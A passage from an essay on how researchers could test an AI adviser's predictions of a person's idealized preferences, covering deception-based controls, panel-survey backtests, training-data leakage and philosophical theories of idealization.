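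The 15 points may also be too harsh on the adviser, because a stranger's prediction can happen to be right. Suppose that in 60% of cases the stranger's file contains the same recommendation as the person's own, and that people endorse that recommendation 80% of the time whichever file it came from. If e is the endorsement rate for recommendations that differ from their own,

0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × e = 0.65

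so e is 42.5%, and the difference between the adviser's recommendation for a person and a different one is 37.5 points. Giving people the opposite of their own prediction avoids the overlap but creates another problem. If the opposite of leaving a third to charity is leaving the disabled daughter nothing, nearly everyone will reject it, and the adviser will look discriminating without knowing anything about Ana. A better false prediction would come from a widow with similar wealth and a similar family for whom the adviser recommended something else. It should also be as long as the true one and give as many reasons, given what Hackenburg and colleagues found about the number of claims.

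Even a large difference could come from an adviser that just tells people what they already think. Suppose the adviser predicts that 300 of the 400 people shown their own predictions would keep their present plans, and 90% of them agree. It predicts that the other 100 would change their plans, and 50% of them agree. Overall endorsement is (270 + 50) ÷ 400, or 80%, but half of the people predicted to change their plans reject that prediction. Researchers should report the two kinds of prediction separately, each with its own control.

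False predictions raise an ethical problem, because Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest that some participants might adopt them. A person who dies before the researchers explain the deception could leave a will that reflects a prediction made from a stranger's file. Researchers can reduce this risk by telling all participants at the start that the prediction they see may be someone else's. Participants in both groups would probably then agree with the predictions less often, but the comparison between groups would still be fair.

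The sealed design needs no deception, since nobody has to read anything false about themselves. Once the researchers have everyone's final answers, they can compare each answer with the sealed prediction for that person and with those for other people. If 45% of answers match the prediction made for that person and 30% match one made for someone else, the adviser has learned something about individuals.

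### Which moment counts

Researchers also have to decide when to ask. Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, want algorithms to act as "thought partners" that help people make better decisions by their own standards. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from the philosopher John Rawls and use it for what a person would choose after carefully considering all the information available at the time. A person's error is then

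ε(X) = D(X) − D\*(X)

where D is the actual choice, D\* is the considered one, and X stands for the person's preferences and circumstances. Ludwig and colleagues say that a decision is not compromised if new events change its pros and cons, or if life changes what the person wants. If Ana regrets the bequest at 80 because her daughter's care turned out to cost twice what anyone had expected, the adviser's prediction could still have been right.

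Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, supports the general aim but objects that this definition rules out a real problem. People may be satisfied with a choice when they reflect on it, then regret it months, years or decades later. He asks which assessment should decide whether the person is better off, citing a seventy-year-old whose choice passed a test of reflection but "didn't survive time and experience." He describes his family's first car, a Maruti 800, as a good choice partly because they would have chosen it again after living with it.

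Their dispute is largely about the idealization procedure. Ludwig and colleagues idealize Ana's reasoning but limit her to the information she could have had in March. Railton's A+ has complete knowledge, which would include what the care will cost and what it is like to be 85. So the same change of mind can count against a prediction under one procedure but not the other.

| Why Ana later rejects the prediction | Information available in March | Full information |
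|---|---|---|
| She finally weighs the promise to her son, which she had known about all along | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| Her daughter's care costs twice what anyone expected | Doesn't count | Counts against it |
| A religious conversion changes what she cares about | Doesn't count | Counts only if full information would also have changed her |

Ludwig and colleagues themselves use later regret as evidence that people save too little, citing a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more. By their definition, this regret is evidence of a mistake only if the reasons for saving more were available when these people were younger. Those reasons were plausibly available if the regret comes from the ordinary costs of old age, but less plausibly if it comes from an unexpected divorce.

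To apply either standard, researchers must find out why Ana changed her mind. They can ask her, but people in the choice blindness experiments gave fluent reasons for opinions they had never expressed. A record kept during the process would be more reliable. Ana could note new events and reasons each month, and the adviser could seal conditional predictions in March, such as one share if her daughter's benefits continue and a different share if they stop.

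Ludwig and colleagues suggest a quicker test that doesn't require waiting to see whether users regret their choices. Researchers would give a small random sample of users new suggestions and descriptions of the same decision. People who had reached reflective equilibrium should be less likely to change their choices. They call the test imperfect, and Nagaraj points out that it assumes a short time horizon. A stubborn person who never reconsiders would also pass it.

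Nagaraj tried the general idea on two simulated car buyers, one of which he had designed to be swayed toward a luxury car against its "reflective" preference. A general message about practicality didn't correct the biased buyer, but a personal prompt to reflect did. He calls this a "finger exercise," and it can't settle which moment counts for people, because he knew the simulated buyer's reflective preference from having written it, and there is no such record of Ana's.

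### Adaptation, regret and dropout

Waiting longer gives Ana more experience to judge from, but it also gives her more time to get used to whatever she has done. If she follows the adviser and gives the money away this year, she can't get it back, and the charity will send her photographs of the children it has helped. Nagaraj cites research suggesting that people value outcomes more, and regret them less, when they feel the decision was theirs.

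Suppose 75% of people who give later approve of having given, and 75% of similar people who don't give later approve of having kept the money. An adviser could then reach 75% endorsement with either recommendation, if people followed it. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for the person's final view before anyone acts on the prediction. This is easier with a will than with a hospital admission, because Ana can revise her will as often as she likes while she is alive.

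Regret is also biased, because people often feel it after the time when they would have had to make the sacrifices. A retiree who wishes she had saved more would enjoy the extra money now, but she would have had to cut her spending at 40. Ludwig and colleagues mention someone who saves more by traveling less to see rapidly aging parents. At 70, that person might be grateful for the savings, or might give them all up to have made the visits. Researchers should therefore ask people whether they would accept the whole trade, including what they would have had to give up.

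Long delays also reduce the number of people who answer. Participants in their seventies may die or become too ill to reply, and people annoyed by their prediction may be the first to stop responding. These losses can undermine even the comparison with false predictions. Suppose 30% of each group drop out, and among those who remain, 80% of the people given real predictions and 65% of those given false ones endorse them. The difference among everyone who started could then be anywhere from −19.5 to +40.5 points. The range is probably much narrower if the people who dropped out had initially answered much like those who stayed, but researchers can check this only if they recorded the initial answers.

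Researchers should register the dates when they will ask the person, along with the predictions. For Ana, they might choose six months, two years and five years. The last answer shouldn't automatically overrule the earlier ones. At 76 she may know more about her daughter's needs than she did at 71, but she may also be frightened of running out of money or have early dementia. Her answer could then be further from her idealized preference than the one she gave after six months.

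## Testing predicted value change on long-running attitude surveys

Checking a prediction about how someone's views will change over five years normally means waiting five years, but researchers have already recorded such changes for decades in panel surveys. These surveys ask the same people the same questions every year or two, in rounds called waves. Researchers can backtest a model on these records by giving it each person's early answers, having it predict the later ones, and comparing its predictions with the answers the person later gave.

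Suppose a panel survey asked several thousand retired people in 2016, 2018 and 2020 to rate, on a scale of 0 to 10, how strongly they favored leaving money to charity. The adviser would get each person's 2016 and 2018 answers, along with whatever else the survey had recorded about that person, and predict their 2020 answer.

### Scoring a backtest

The simplest forecast is that everyone will repeat their last answer. The skill score measures how much a model improves on it:

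skill = 1 − (model's average squared error ÷ average squared error of predicting no change)

If predicting no change has an average squared error of 4 and the model has an average squared error of 3, the model's skill is 25%. A perfect model has a skill of 100%, and a model that does worse than predicting no change has negative skill.

Predicting no change is a hard baseline to beat because many people's answers fluctuate around a stable position. Suppose this is true of everyone, and that each answer equals the person's settled position plus an independent fluctuation with variance 1. Predicting that a person's new answer will match their last one then has an average squared error of 2, because both answers fluctuate. Predicting that each person's latest change will continue has a much larger error.

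| Forecast | Average squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| The latest change continues | 6 | −200% |
| Same as the last answer | 2 | 0% |
| Average of the last two answers | 1.5 | 25% |
| Average of the last four answers | 1.25 | 37.5% |
| The settled position itself | 1 | 50% |

The last three forecasts have positive skill even though nobody in this example has changed. A model could therefore beat the no-change baseline just by smoothing out fluctuations. To show that it can predict change, it also has to beat a simple formula that averages each person's earlier answers and pulls extreme ones toward the group's average.

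Fluctuation also makes people look less stable than they are. If researchers know how reliable the answers are, they can correct for this:

true correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability in one wave × reliability in the other)

If answers in two waves correlate at 0.6 and each wave has a reliability of 0.75, the true correlation is 0.6 ÷ 0.75, or 0.8. But if the reliability is only 0.6, the true correlation is 1, so nobody's real position has moved relative to anyone else's. The estimate of real change therefore depends heavily on the reliability. Researchers can estimate reliability by repeating the questions after two weeks, as Park and colleagues did, but people who remember their first answers will seem more reliable than they are.

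A third wave helps separate lasting change from fluctuation. If reliability is 0.75 and lasting changes accumulate at a steady rate, a true correlation of 0.8 between neighboring waves falls to 0.8², or 0.64, between the first wave and the third. The observed correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.48. If people only fluctuate, the observed correlation stays at 0.6 however far apart the waves are.

### How much lasting change there is to predict

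Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, applied similar reasoning to 183 questions from the General Social Survey. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey included three panels of American adults, each interviewed three times over four years. For each question, Kiley and Vaisey fitted the equation

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

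Here β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and φ is the weight on the second. If people fluctuate around a settled position, the first two answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people make lasting changes, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ moves toward 1.

Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for about 40% of the questions. They found some for most of the others, but φ was usually below 0.6. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all these changes had been fluctuations, about half of the 257 would have kept their new answer at the third interview. The actual number was 147, about 18 more than half, so Kiley and Vaisey found evidence of lasting change in only about 18 people, or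 less than 1% of the sample.

This figure is probably too low by half. If L people changed for good, and the rest of the 257 were equally likely to keep their new answer or go back, then

L + (257 − L) ÷ 2 = 147

so L is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. Kiley and Vaisey report that by their method, lasting change was below 1% for most questions and never above 5%. Doubling these figures gives 2% and 10%, which still leaves few people for a model to identify.

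Some attitudes were less settled. All six questions about gay rights showed evidence of lasting change while leading politicians were also changing their positions. On some questions, such as whether people call themselves liberal or conservative, the evidence of lasting change came entirely from people aged 30 or younger. A backtest on young adults would have more change to predict, but would be weaker evidence of how well the adviser can predict changes in a 71-year-old.

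Later studies seem to disagree about whether adults change. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, analyzed the same questions separately in each panel with a different method. A model of settled positions fit better in 71% of 536 cases, a model of lasting change fit better in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used panels lasting up to 36 years and a model in which each person could have their own upward or downward trend. This model fit better than one of settled positions for 297 of 428 questions.

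Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues point out in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the two sides mostly agree about how much people change. Lersch found lasting change on most questions, but it averaged only about 0.07 standard deviations over ten years. If answers on a 0-to-10 scale had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, this would be a change of less than a fifth of a point per decade.

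Edelmann and colleagues divided the variation in answers to 609 questions, from seven panels in five countries, into three parts. Stable differences between people typically accounted for 55% to 70% of the variation, fluctuation for 22% to 37%, and lasting individual change for 3% to 8%. Since fluctuation is several times larger than lasting change, even an excellent model of lasting change would leave most of the difference between a person's answers in two waves unexplained.

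### Whether people foresee their own changes

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much their personalities, values and preferences had changed in the past ten years, or would change in the next ten. People of all ages believed that they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from now on. If Ana feels that nobody needs a model to predict her attitudes because she knows they won't change, these results suggest that she shouldn't be so sure.

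Quoidbach and colleagues did not have each person's later answers, so they compared the predictions of people of one age with the recollections of people ten years older. For example, if 40-year-olds predicted less change than 50-year-olds remembered, the 40-year-olds were probably underestimating how much they would change. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that this comparison relies on memory instead of data on actual change. If the 50-year-olds exaggerate how different they used to be, the gap could appear even when the 40-year-olds' predictions are right. The small amount of lasting change in panel surveys makes this objection more plausible, at least for attitudes.

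The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a different problem that he said "kills a big chunk of the paper", and the statistics blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) accepts his criticism. Suppose Ana thinks her support for charity is equally likely to rise or fall by two points. Her best single guess is that it will stay the same, even though she is certain it will change. The distance between people's present and predicted answers would therefore understate how much change they expect. A model that gives its best single guess for each person will also predict less change than occurs, so researchers should ask it for a range of answers with probabilities.

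*Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Harris and Busseri, 2020) defends a test that used panel data. American adults had predicted their life satisfaction ten years ahead, and researchers recorded it nine years later. Most people were accurate or had expected too much change. Quoidbach and colleagues replied that this analysis focused on average trends instead of individual differences. The test also measured life satisfaction rather than values, and people may overestimate how much happier they will become while underestimating how much their priorities will shift.

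Newer panel evidence gives the original claim some support. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, a 2026 study asked 887 Americans how much personality changes between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared their estimates with data on 166,971 people from eight panels. Participants usually underestimated the net change. But they were estimating how people in general change, and someone who underestimates that could still predict her own change accurately.

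A panel could settle the question for attitudes by asking people to predict their own answers in the next wave. These predictions would be another baseline for judging the adviser. If Ana predicts her own answers better than the adviser does, she has little reason to consult it about ordinary changes, though it might still be better at predicting how she would react to facts she hasn't learned.

### What language models have predicted so far

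Language models have done well at predicting survey answers from other years, but mostly in tests that don't require them to predict how anyone changes. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) used the main General Social Survey from 1972 to 2021, with 68,846 people and 3,699 questions. They removed all the answers to some questions in some years, then predicted them with a system that combined a language model's representation of the question with information learned about each respondent and year.

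Given one person who had agreed with a statement and one who had disagreed, the system identified which was which 86% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 85% when the missing year came after every year for which it had seen answers to that question.

However, the main survey samples different people each time. To predict what someone thought about same-sex marriage in 2010, Kim and Lee's system used that person's other answers from 2010, so it never had to predict how the person would change. It also made little use of the information about years. Shuffling that information lowered the score only from 85.7% to 84.9%, while shuffling the information about respondents lowered it to 72.0%.

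In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did follow the same people, using a panel of Dutch households. In one test, models used pre-2023 information about 500 people to predict their answers to the panel's regular 2023 questionnaires. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the answers with no personal information and 50.7% with background facts such as age and income. Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result, 53.6%, when given a summary of each person's past answers and the most relevant of those answers.

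Jia and colleagues drew the past answers from one-off surveys on other subjects, and their baseline was a model that knew nothing about the person. The test therefore measures how well a model can infer one attitude from others. It doesn't show how the model compares with a forecast of no change, which would be an obvious forecast for many questions because the regular questionnaires repeat over time. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) calls simulating people over time an unsolved problem, partly because language models are poor at handling sequences of events.

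Simulated answers can also change between runs without any cause that should change a person's views. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulations with people who had answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. People's answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Simulations using existing methods and one of the Qwen models did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases, although nothing had been introduced between the two rounds to change the answers. A new method reduced this to 7.4%. If a backtest runs the adviser only once per wave, researchers could easily mistake such noise for predicted change, so they should average several runs.

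There are also signs that models mispredict who changes. In an experiment on attitude change reported in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), another version of Peng and colleagues' paper, people with more extreme attitudes changed slightly less than others, while their digital twins changed more than other twins. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared people's reactions to peers' messages with simulations of the same people and found systematic differences. Newer models were not always better. These experiments were short, but an adviser that expects people with the most extreme attitudes to change the most would probably do badly over several years too.

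### Leakage

A language model released in 2026 may have been trained on information about the answers it has to predict for 2010. Its training data almost certainly covers how public opinion changed, so it could predict that a person interviewed in 2006 would become more supportive of same-sex marriage just from the fact that most of the country did. It is unlikely to have memorized one person's questionnaire, although some panels publish anonymous records.

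Suppose people's support for a policy rose by one point on average, and the standard deviation of their changes was two points. A forecast of no change has an average squared error of 1² + 2² = 5. A model that adds one point to everybody's last answer has an error of 4, so its skill is 20%, even though it doesn't predict who changed more than others. Its skill would fall to zero against a forecast that also adds the average change. Even this comparison doesn't remove all leakage, because the model's training data may also show that young people or Democrats changed more than others.

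The questions with the most lasting change, such as those on gay rights, are therefore both the most useful for a backtest and the most exposed to leakage. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) tested models' knowledge of such trends, using surveys of values in 36 countries. The median agreement between the predicted and actual direction of change ranged from 0.71 to 0.89 across models. But nearly every country had moved in the same broad direction, so a model could do well by predicting the same trend everywhere. All four models also predicted too much movement in the countries that had changed least. The researchers then shuffled the changes between periods to test whether the models had captured when opinion changed. If shuffling barely affects how well a model matches the data, the model has captured only the general direction.

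Telling a model to pretend that it is 2006 doesn't remove what it has learned about the years since. It is safer to use a model whose training data end before the answers were collected. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) did this with the 2021 wave of an American panel, using open models with documented cutoff dates. However, it predicted facts such as wages and smoking from people's other characteristics, so it didn't test change. Jia and colleagues ended each person's survey history at 2023 but used newer models, whose training data may include information about Dutch opinion after that year.

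To backtest predictions for 2010, researchers would need a model trained only on text from before that year. Because much less of that text exists, the model would probably be weaker than current ones, and its failures would be little evidence of how they would perform. Researchers would also have to exclude old web pages edited since then.

Waves that a survey organization has collected but not yet released are easier to use. A current model can't have seen these answers, although it may have read other polls from the same months. Only predictions registered before a new wave begins avoid both problems, because the events that will shape the answers haven't happened yet. The disadvantage is that by the time a wave arrives two years later, developers will have replaced the model, and researchers will have to decide whether the old model's record applies to its successor.

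### Change without reflection

Even a registered forecast with high skill would show only that the adviser can predict how people change, and people change for many reasons besides learning and reflection. Kiley and Vaisey count any move to a new baseline as updating, whatever caused it. The question with the highest φ in their study was about confidence in the federal executive branch. Its φ was highest in the panel where Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews. People could have kept the same values and still changed their answers because the question now referred to a different administration.

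Social ties can also make changes last. Kiley and Vaisey found relatively strong evidence of lasting change in how often people went to church or a bar, and suggested that the friends people make there keep them coming back. If Ana joined a church and began to favor a larger bequest, the change might persist either because she had thought about strangers' needs or because her new friends would notice if she changed her mind.

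*How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people's values shift in predictable ways over their lives. An adviser could exploit this by predicting the typical changes for Ana's age, without any idea of how she would respond to a good argument. Those changes probably don't belong in her idealized preference, since V\*(Ana, I) concerns Ana as she is this year.

The skill score can rank two advisers in the wrong order. Suppose reflection accounts for 10% of the variance in people's lasting changes, and aging, social pressure and events account for the other 90%. Suppose also that these parts are independent and average out to zero. If we could measure lasting change without any fluctuation, an adviser that perfectly predicted the effects of everything except reflection would have a skill of 90%, while one that perfectly predicted only the effects of reflection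 would have a skill of 10%. A backtest would therefore rank the first adviser higher, even though Ana should prefer the second.

A poor score is therefore also weak evidence against an adviser. Most people probably don't think hard about their values between two waves, so an adviser might predict exactly what they would conclude if they did, yet predict their next answers badly. A backtest is a better test of the narrower skill of telling, from years of answers, which of a person's attitudes are settled and which are open to change. An adviser that mistook Ana's mood in one interview for a deep commitment would start from the wrong picture of her.

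### Following people who learned or deliberated

Researchers could make the test more relevant by limiting it to people who learned about an issue or deliberated on it between waves. They might choose panel members whose scores on a knowledge quiz rose, or who reported taking a course or serving on a citizens' assembly. Learning should account for more of the change in this group than in the whole panel.

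But people who learn also grow older and live through the same events as everyone else. Suppose support for charitable bequests rises by 1.2 points among panel members who learned about charities, and by 0.9 points among similar members who didn't. An adviser that predicted a 1.2-point rise for everyone would get a perfect score if researchers tested it only on the learners, but it would miss the 0.3-point difference between the groups, which is the part that learning might explain. Researchers should therefore have the adviser predict both the change and this difference.

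Even the difference may not come from learning, because people choose what to learn about, as in the comparison of informed and uninformed widows. A panel can sometimes show whether people's knowledge rose before or after their attitudes changed, but both can happen in the two years between interviews.

The restricted group may also be very small. If 5% of a 6,000-person panel learned something substantial about an issue, and 4% of those people permanently changed their views, there would be only 12 lasting changes to predict. Combining many issues or using a larger panel would help. The British panel used in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) had at least 41,601 respondents in each of its 15 waves.

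A better solution is to prompt learning by inviting a random half of an existing panel to a deliberative poll between two survey waves. Researchers would then have years of answers from each participant, instead of only answers from just before and after the poll.

Averaging these answers would reduce the effect of fluctuation. If a single answer fluctuates with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one answer before the event and one after it has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or 2.8 points. Averaging four answers before and four after reduces this to 2 × √(1/4 + 1/4), or 1.4 points. But the later answers would take years to collect, and the effects of deliberation may fade in that time, as most of them did within ten months of the weekend in Dallas. Researchers should therefore also report each wave separately, so that an average over eight years doesn't hide a change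 that lasted six months.

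## Why a test of idealized preferences presupposes a theory of idealization

If Ana joins a church and becomes more generous, researchers can record the change, but the record won't tell them whether it brought her closer to her idealized preference. The same difficulty arises with every proxy, and it leads to a general objection to testing the adviser:

1. Nobody can observe Ana's idealized preference, so researchers can only test a prediction of it against a proxy.
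2. A proxy is evidence about that preference only if it moves people toward the ideal, or at least shows in which direction the ideal lies.
3. The direction depends on what counts as the ideal, and only a theory of idealization can specify that.
4. So if a prediction passes the test, the result supports it only for people who already accept the theory.

The argument doesn't apply to procedures that people can complete, such as a weekend of organized deliberation, unless someone treats the participants' final answers as a step toward what they would want after unlimited reflection.

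Treating them this way requires the psychological assumption that more deliberation would carry people further in the same direction, and the value assumption that more deliberation makes people's preferences a better guide to their good. Researchers can partly check the first assumption by holding longer events, but they can't check the second that way.

### Three ways to choose the procedure

Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Deciding whether her idealized self would have read it requires a theory of idealization.

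Suppose a novel makes its readers more selfish. A randomized experiment would show the effect, the readers' choices could be consistent, and a year later they might still say that the book had opened their eyes. Even if an adviser had predicted all of this in advance, we still wouldn't know from these proxies whether the novel had given its readers an insight or brainwashed them.

Someone therefore has to decide which experiences belong in the procedure. Carlsmith considers three ways of deciding and finds problems with all of them.

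One approach is to look for a procedure that is right whatever the person's own attitudes are. Carlsmith finds full information the most plausible candidate, partly because it prevents mistakes about means. Alfred, who wants his robot puppy to be happy, would stop wanting this if he knew it was a robot. But learning more about New York and San Francisco wouldn't show Francene which of her circular preferences to drop, and Ana could know everything about malaria and about her daughter's future and still be torn between them. Theorists therefore add requirements such as calm, empathy or vivid imagination. Each addition involves a value judgment, since no fact about the world shows that it is better to decide calmly than passionately. Carlsmith also worries that a fully informed being would be too alien to have any authority. It seems strange to ask what an ant would value if it had full information,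 and he wonders why humans should be different.

Another way to choose a procedure is to use the person's actual attitudes. The altruist doesn't want the novel to change her, so her procedure leaves it out. But Ana may have no settled view about procedures. She might trust thinking alone on some days and a long talk with her sister on others. Idealizing her views about procedures would itself require a procedure, and she hasn't settled on one. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting methods to choose one by using the best method.

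It is also unclear why Ana's preferences about procedures should overrule all her other preferences. If she learned that her favorite procedure would make her stop caring about her daughter, she could reasonably treat that as a reason to reject it. And some people would choose a procedure that protected their false beliefs. If their actual attitudes determine which procedure is right for them, that choice can't be a mistake.

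The remaining option is to let the person's idealized attitudes decide. This would correct such mistakes, but it is circular, because someone must already have chosen a procedure to idealize those attitudes. Requiring only that people endorse the procedure after going through it doesn't single out one procedure, because the altruist will be glad of her choice whether or not she reads the novel. Carlsmith points out that a brainwasher could also make victims approve of the brainwashing. So when people later endorse a prediction, that can't show that they went through the right procedure.

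Adding more checks doesn't help much. Suppose we define Ana's good as what ten copies of her would want after thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. We could still ask why there aren't a hundred copies, or who checks the ten that approve the steps.

### Why idealize at all?

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) doubts that people who think our preferences determine what is good for us have any reason to idealize those preferences. He compares idealizing them to replacing a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a slow watch would be right by definition and a new battery would improve nothing.

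Ana's adviser is like an ordinary watch because, once someone has specified the procedure, V\*(Ana, I) doesn't depend on the adviser's output. It therefore makes sense to give the adviser better data. Enoch questions the reason for informing Ana herself, because if her preferences make things good for her, it isn't obvious what the information would make more accurate. He accepts that actual preferences often give implausible answers and that idealized ones may do better. But he thinks most theorists who idealize have no justification for it beyond getting the answers they already wanted. He makes a partial exception for those who openly offer their theory as a replacement for our ordinary idea of value.

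Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that information gives people an accurate understanding of the options. Suppose we want to find out which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. We might have her rinse her mouth between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. These precautions help her learn what each flavor is like, and we can take them without any view about which flavor she *should* prefer. (Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, so the dispute didn't end there.)

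Sobel's reply seems right about facts. If Ana believes that a course of medicine costs a hundred times its real price, her preference is about a bequest that doesn't exist. His reply therefore gives some support to the information experiments and to varying the order in which participants learn the facts. It gives less support to procedures that make people dispassionate or consistent, because someone can understand her options perfectly and still feel strongly or have conflicting preferences. It also doesn't settle the case of the novel, since the converts and the altruists would disagree about who understands the options better.

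Sobel also argues that nobody who wanted to rig a theory to get particular answers would choose full information, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. Simulated advisers make such rigging easier, because a developer could run five procedures in an afternoon and keep the one whose recommendations they like best. Anyone who tests an adviser should therefore register the procedure before seeing what it recommends.

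### No rational self to recover

Behavioral economists face a similar problem when someone's choices are inconsistent. Many of them try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, a method known as preference purification. For example, Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers about such treatments conflict. The economists would fit a model in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses, remove both tendencies, and choose the treatment that the corrected model favors.

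Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They know of no psychological basis for such an agent. The patient in the survey knew the risk was 1%, so giving it more weight than expected utility theory allows wasn't a mistake about the probability.

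They illustrate the objection with Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe but unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control, so he knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better for him, SuperReasoner breaks no rule of sound reasoning by also taking the more prominent one. In that case, Joe has no "real" preference for the cafeteria manager to discover and satisfy.

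Savage's change of mind about Allais's lotteries can be read the same way. To decide which of his two conflicting choices to reverse, Savage asked himself whether he would trade a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He felt more confident about that answer, so he used it to decide the others. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but it doesn't show that he had held the resulting preference all along.

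They do accept a more modest use of these methods, which they call regularization. A model of unemployment may need every worker to have one home, so the modeler picks one address for a worker who has two. This can be a sensible simplification, but it doesn't show where the worker truly lives. The adviser's figure of one third might be the same kind of simplification.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without an inner agent. He bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. But several sets of attitudes can fit together equally well. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that a rational person would have complete and consistent preferences, but argues that this may not settle what those preferences would be. Someone may be torn between a small apartment near work and a large one near the woods.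 Rationality may require her to rank them without requiring a particular ranking. Until she settles on one, it can be indeterminate which apartment is better for her by her own standards.

Suppose Ana's attitudes imply only that the share for charity should be between a tenth and a third. If an adviser reports exactly one third, it has added something that didn't come from her. Thoma warns that analysts tend to fill gaps like this with their own values, such as health or a neutral attitude to risk. She points to an alternative by Bernheim and Rangel, who set aside choices that involved a clear mistake, then rank two options only if the person's remaining choices between them agree across contexts. An adviser that followed this approach would report the range.

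### Repeated correction

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes a similar circle in the early study of heat. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, scientists needed to know the temperature, which required a thermometer they could trust. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), he argues that they escaped the circle by starting from an imperfect standard, people's sense of hot and cold, and repeatedly improving it. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers without assuming that he knew the true temperature, by checking whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely.

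Ana and her adviser could correct each other in the same way. The adviser might start from judgments Ana is sure of, such as that a promise to her son matters and that a false belief about medicine shouldn't decide anything. If it then showed her that another of her judgments depended on which letter she had reread that morning, she might revise that judgment, and her revised judgments could become the standard for the next round.

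However, talking to the adviser may change Ana's judgments, whereas measuring a room's temperature hardly changes it. She and the adviser could agree more and more just because she was adopting its views. Someone who started the process after reading the egoist novel might also reach a stable agreement, but a very different one.

To test whether advisers merely persuade people, researchers could randomly assign people to advisers that begin with different recommendations. If people in similar situations reached similar conclusions whatever their adviser first recommended, mere persuasion would be a less likely explanation, though the conclusions could still reflect assumptions that all the advisers shared. If people stayed close to their adviser's first recommendation, their conclusions would be no better than that recommendation.

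### Agreement across rival theories

We may not need to know which theory is right if they all give the same answer. Suppose researchers recruit people in circumstances like Ana's, who would currently leave an average of 5% of their estates to charity. The researchers test these people with four proxies and run each test in three versions, because supporters of different theories would design it differently.

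Supporters of full information would give participants every available fact about charities and about the participants' children's needs. People who only want to make present values consistent would supply just the facts that participants ask for. Supporters of an impartial observer like Firth's would describe everyone's needs without revealing which person is the participant's own child. The table gives invented figures for the average share for charity after each test.

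| Theory | Information experiment | Correcting conflicting choices | Deliberation | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 20% | 15% | 25% | 15% |
| Consistency of present values | 10% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Impartiality | 60% | 40% | 50% | 35% |

All twelve figures are at least 10%, so the conclusion that people like Ana would give at least a tenth doesn't depend on which of these theories is right. The conclusion that they would give at least a third does depend on the theory, because only the impartial versions support it. The highest figure is 25% for full information and 15% for consistency.

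Ana's adviser was told to assume full information and long reflection, so a third looks too high by the standard closest to its instructions, at least for the average person in her position. This result is useful even to someone who rejects the full-information theory, since it shows that the adviser may be answering its own question incorrectly.

Averaging the table would be a mistake. The twelve figures average about 25%, but adding a second version of impartiality with the same four results would raise the average to 31%. Anyone could move the average toward a favored answer by splitting one theory into several. Reporting the range avoids this trick, though the range still depends on which theories are included. For example, someone who thinks parents have a duty to pass on everything they own might add a row of zeros.

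Theories, like repeated runs, can also agree because of a shared cause. If all the participants come from a culture that admires giving, every version of every test may lead to a larger bequest. Theories are also most likely to agree on easy questions. Carlsmith thinks that none of his plausible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, but Ana didn't need an adviser for questions like that. She wants to know how to weigh her daughter against strangers, and the rows in the table differ most on that question.

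### Letting Ana choose, or helping her reason

Ana could choose the row herself, and a standard she chose would be less of an imposition than one a developer chose for her. But this still lets her actual attitudes decide, so it has the problems that Carlsmith found. The experiments on axioms also suggest that her choice would depend on how someone presented the procedures to her.

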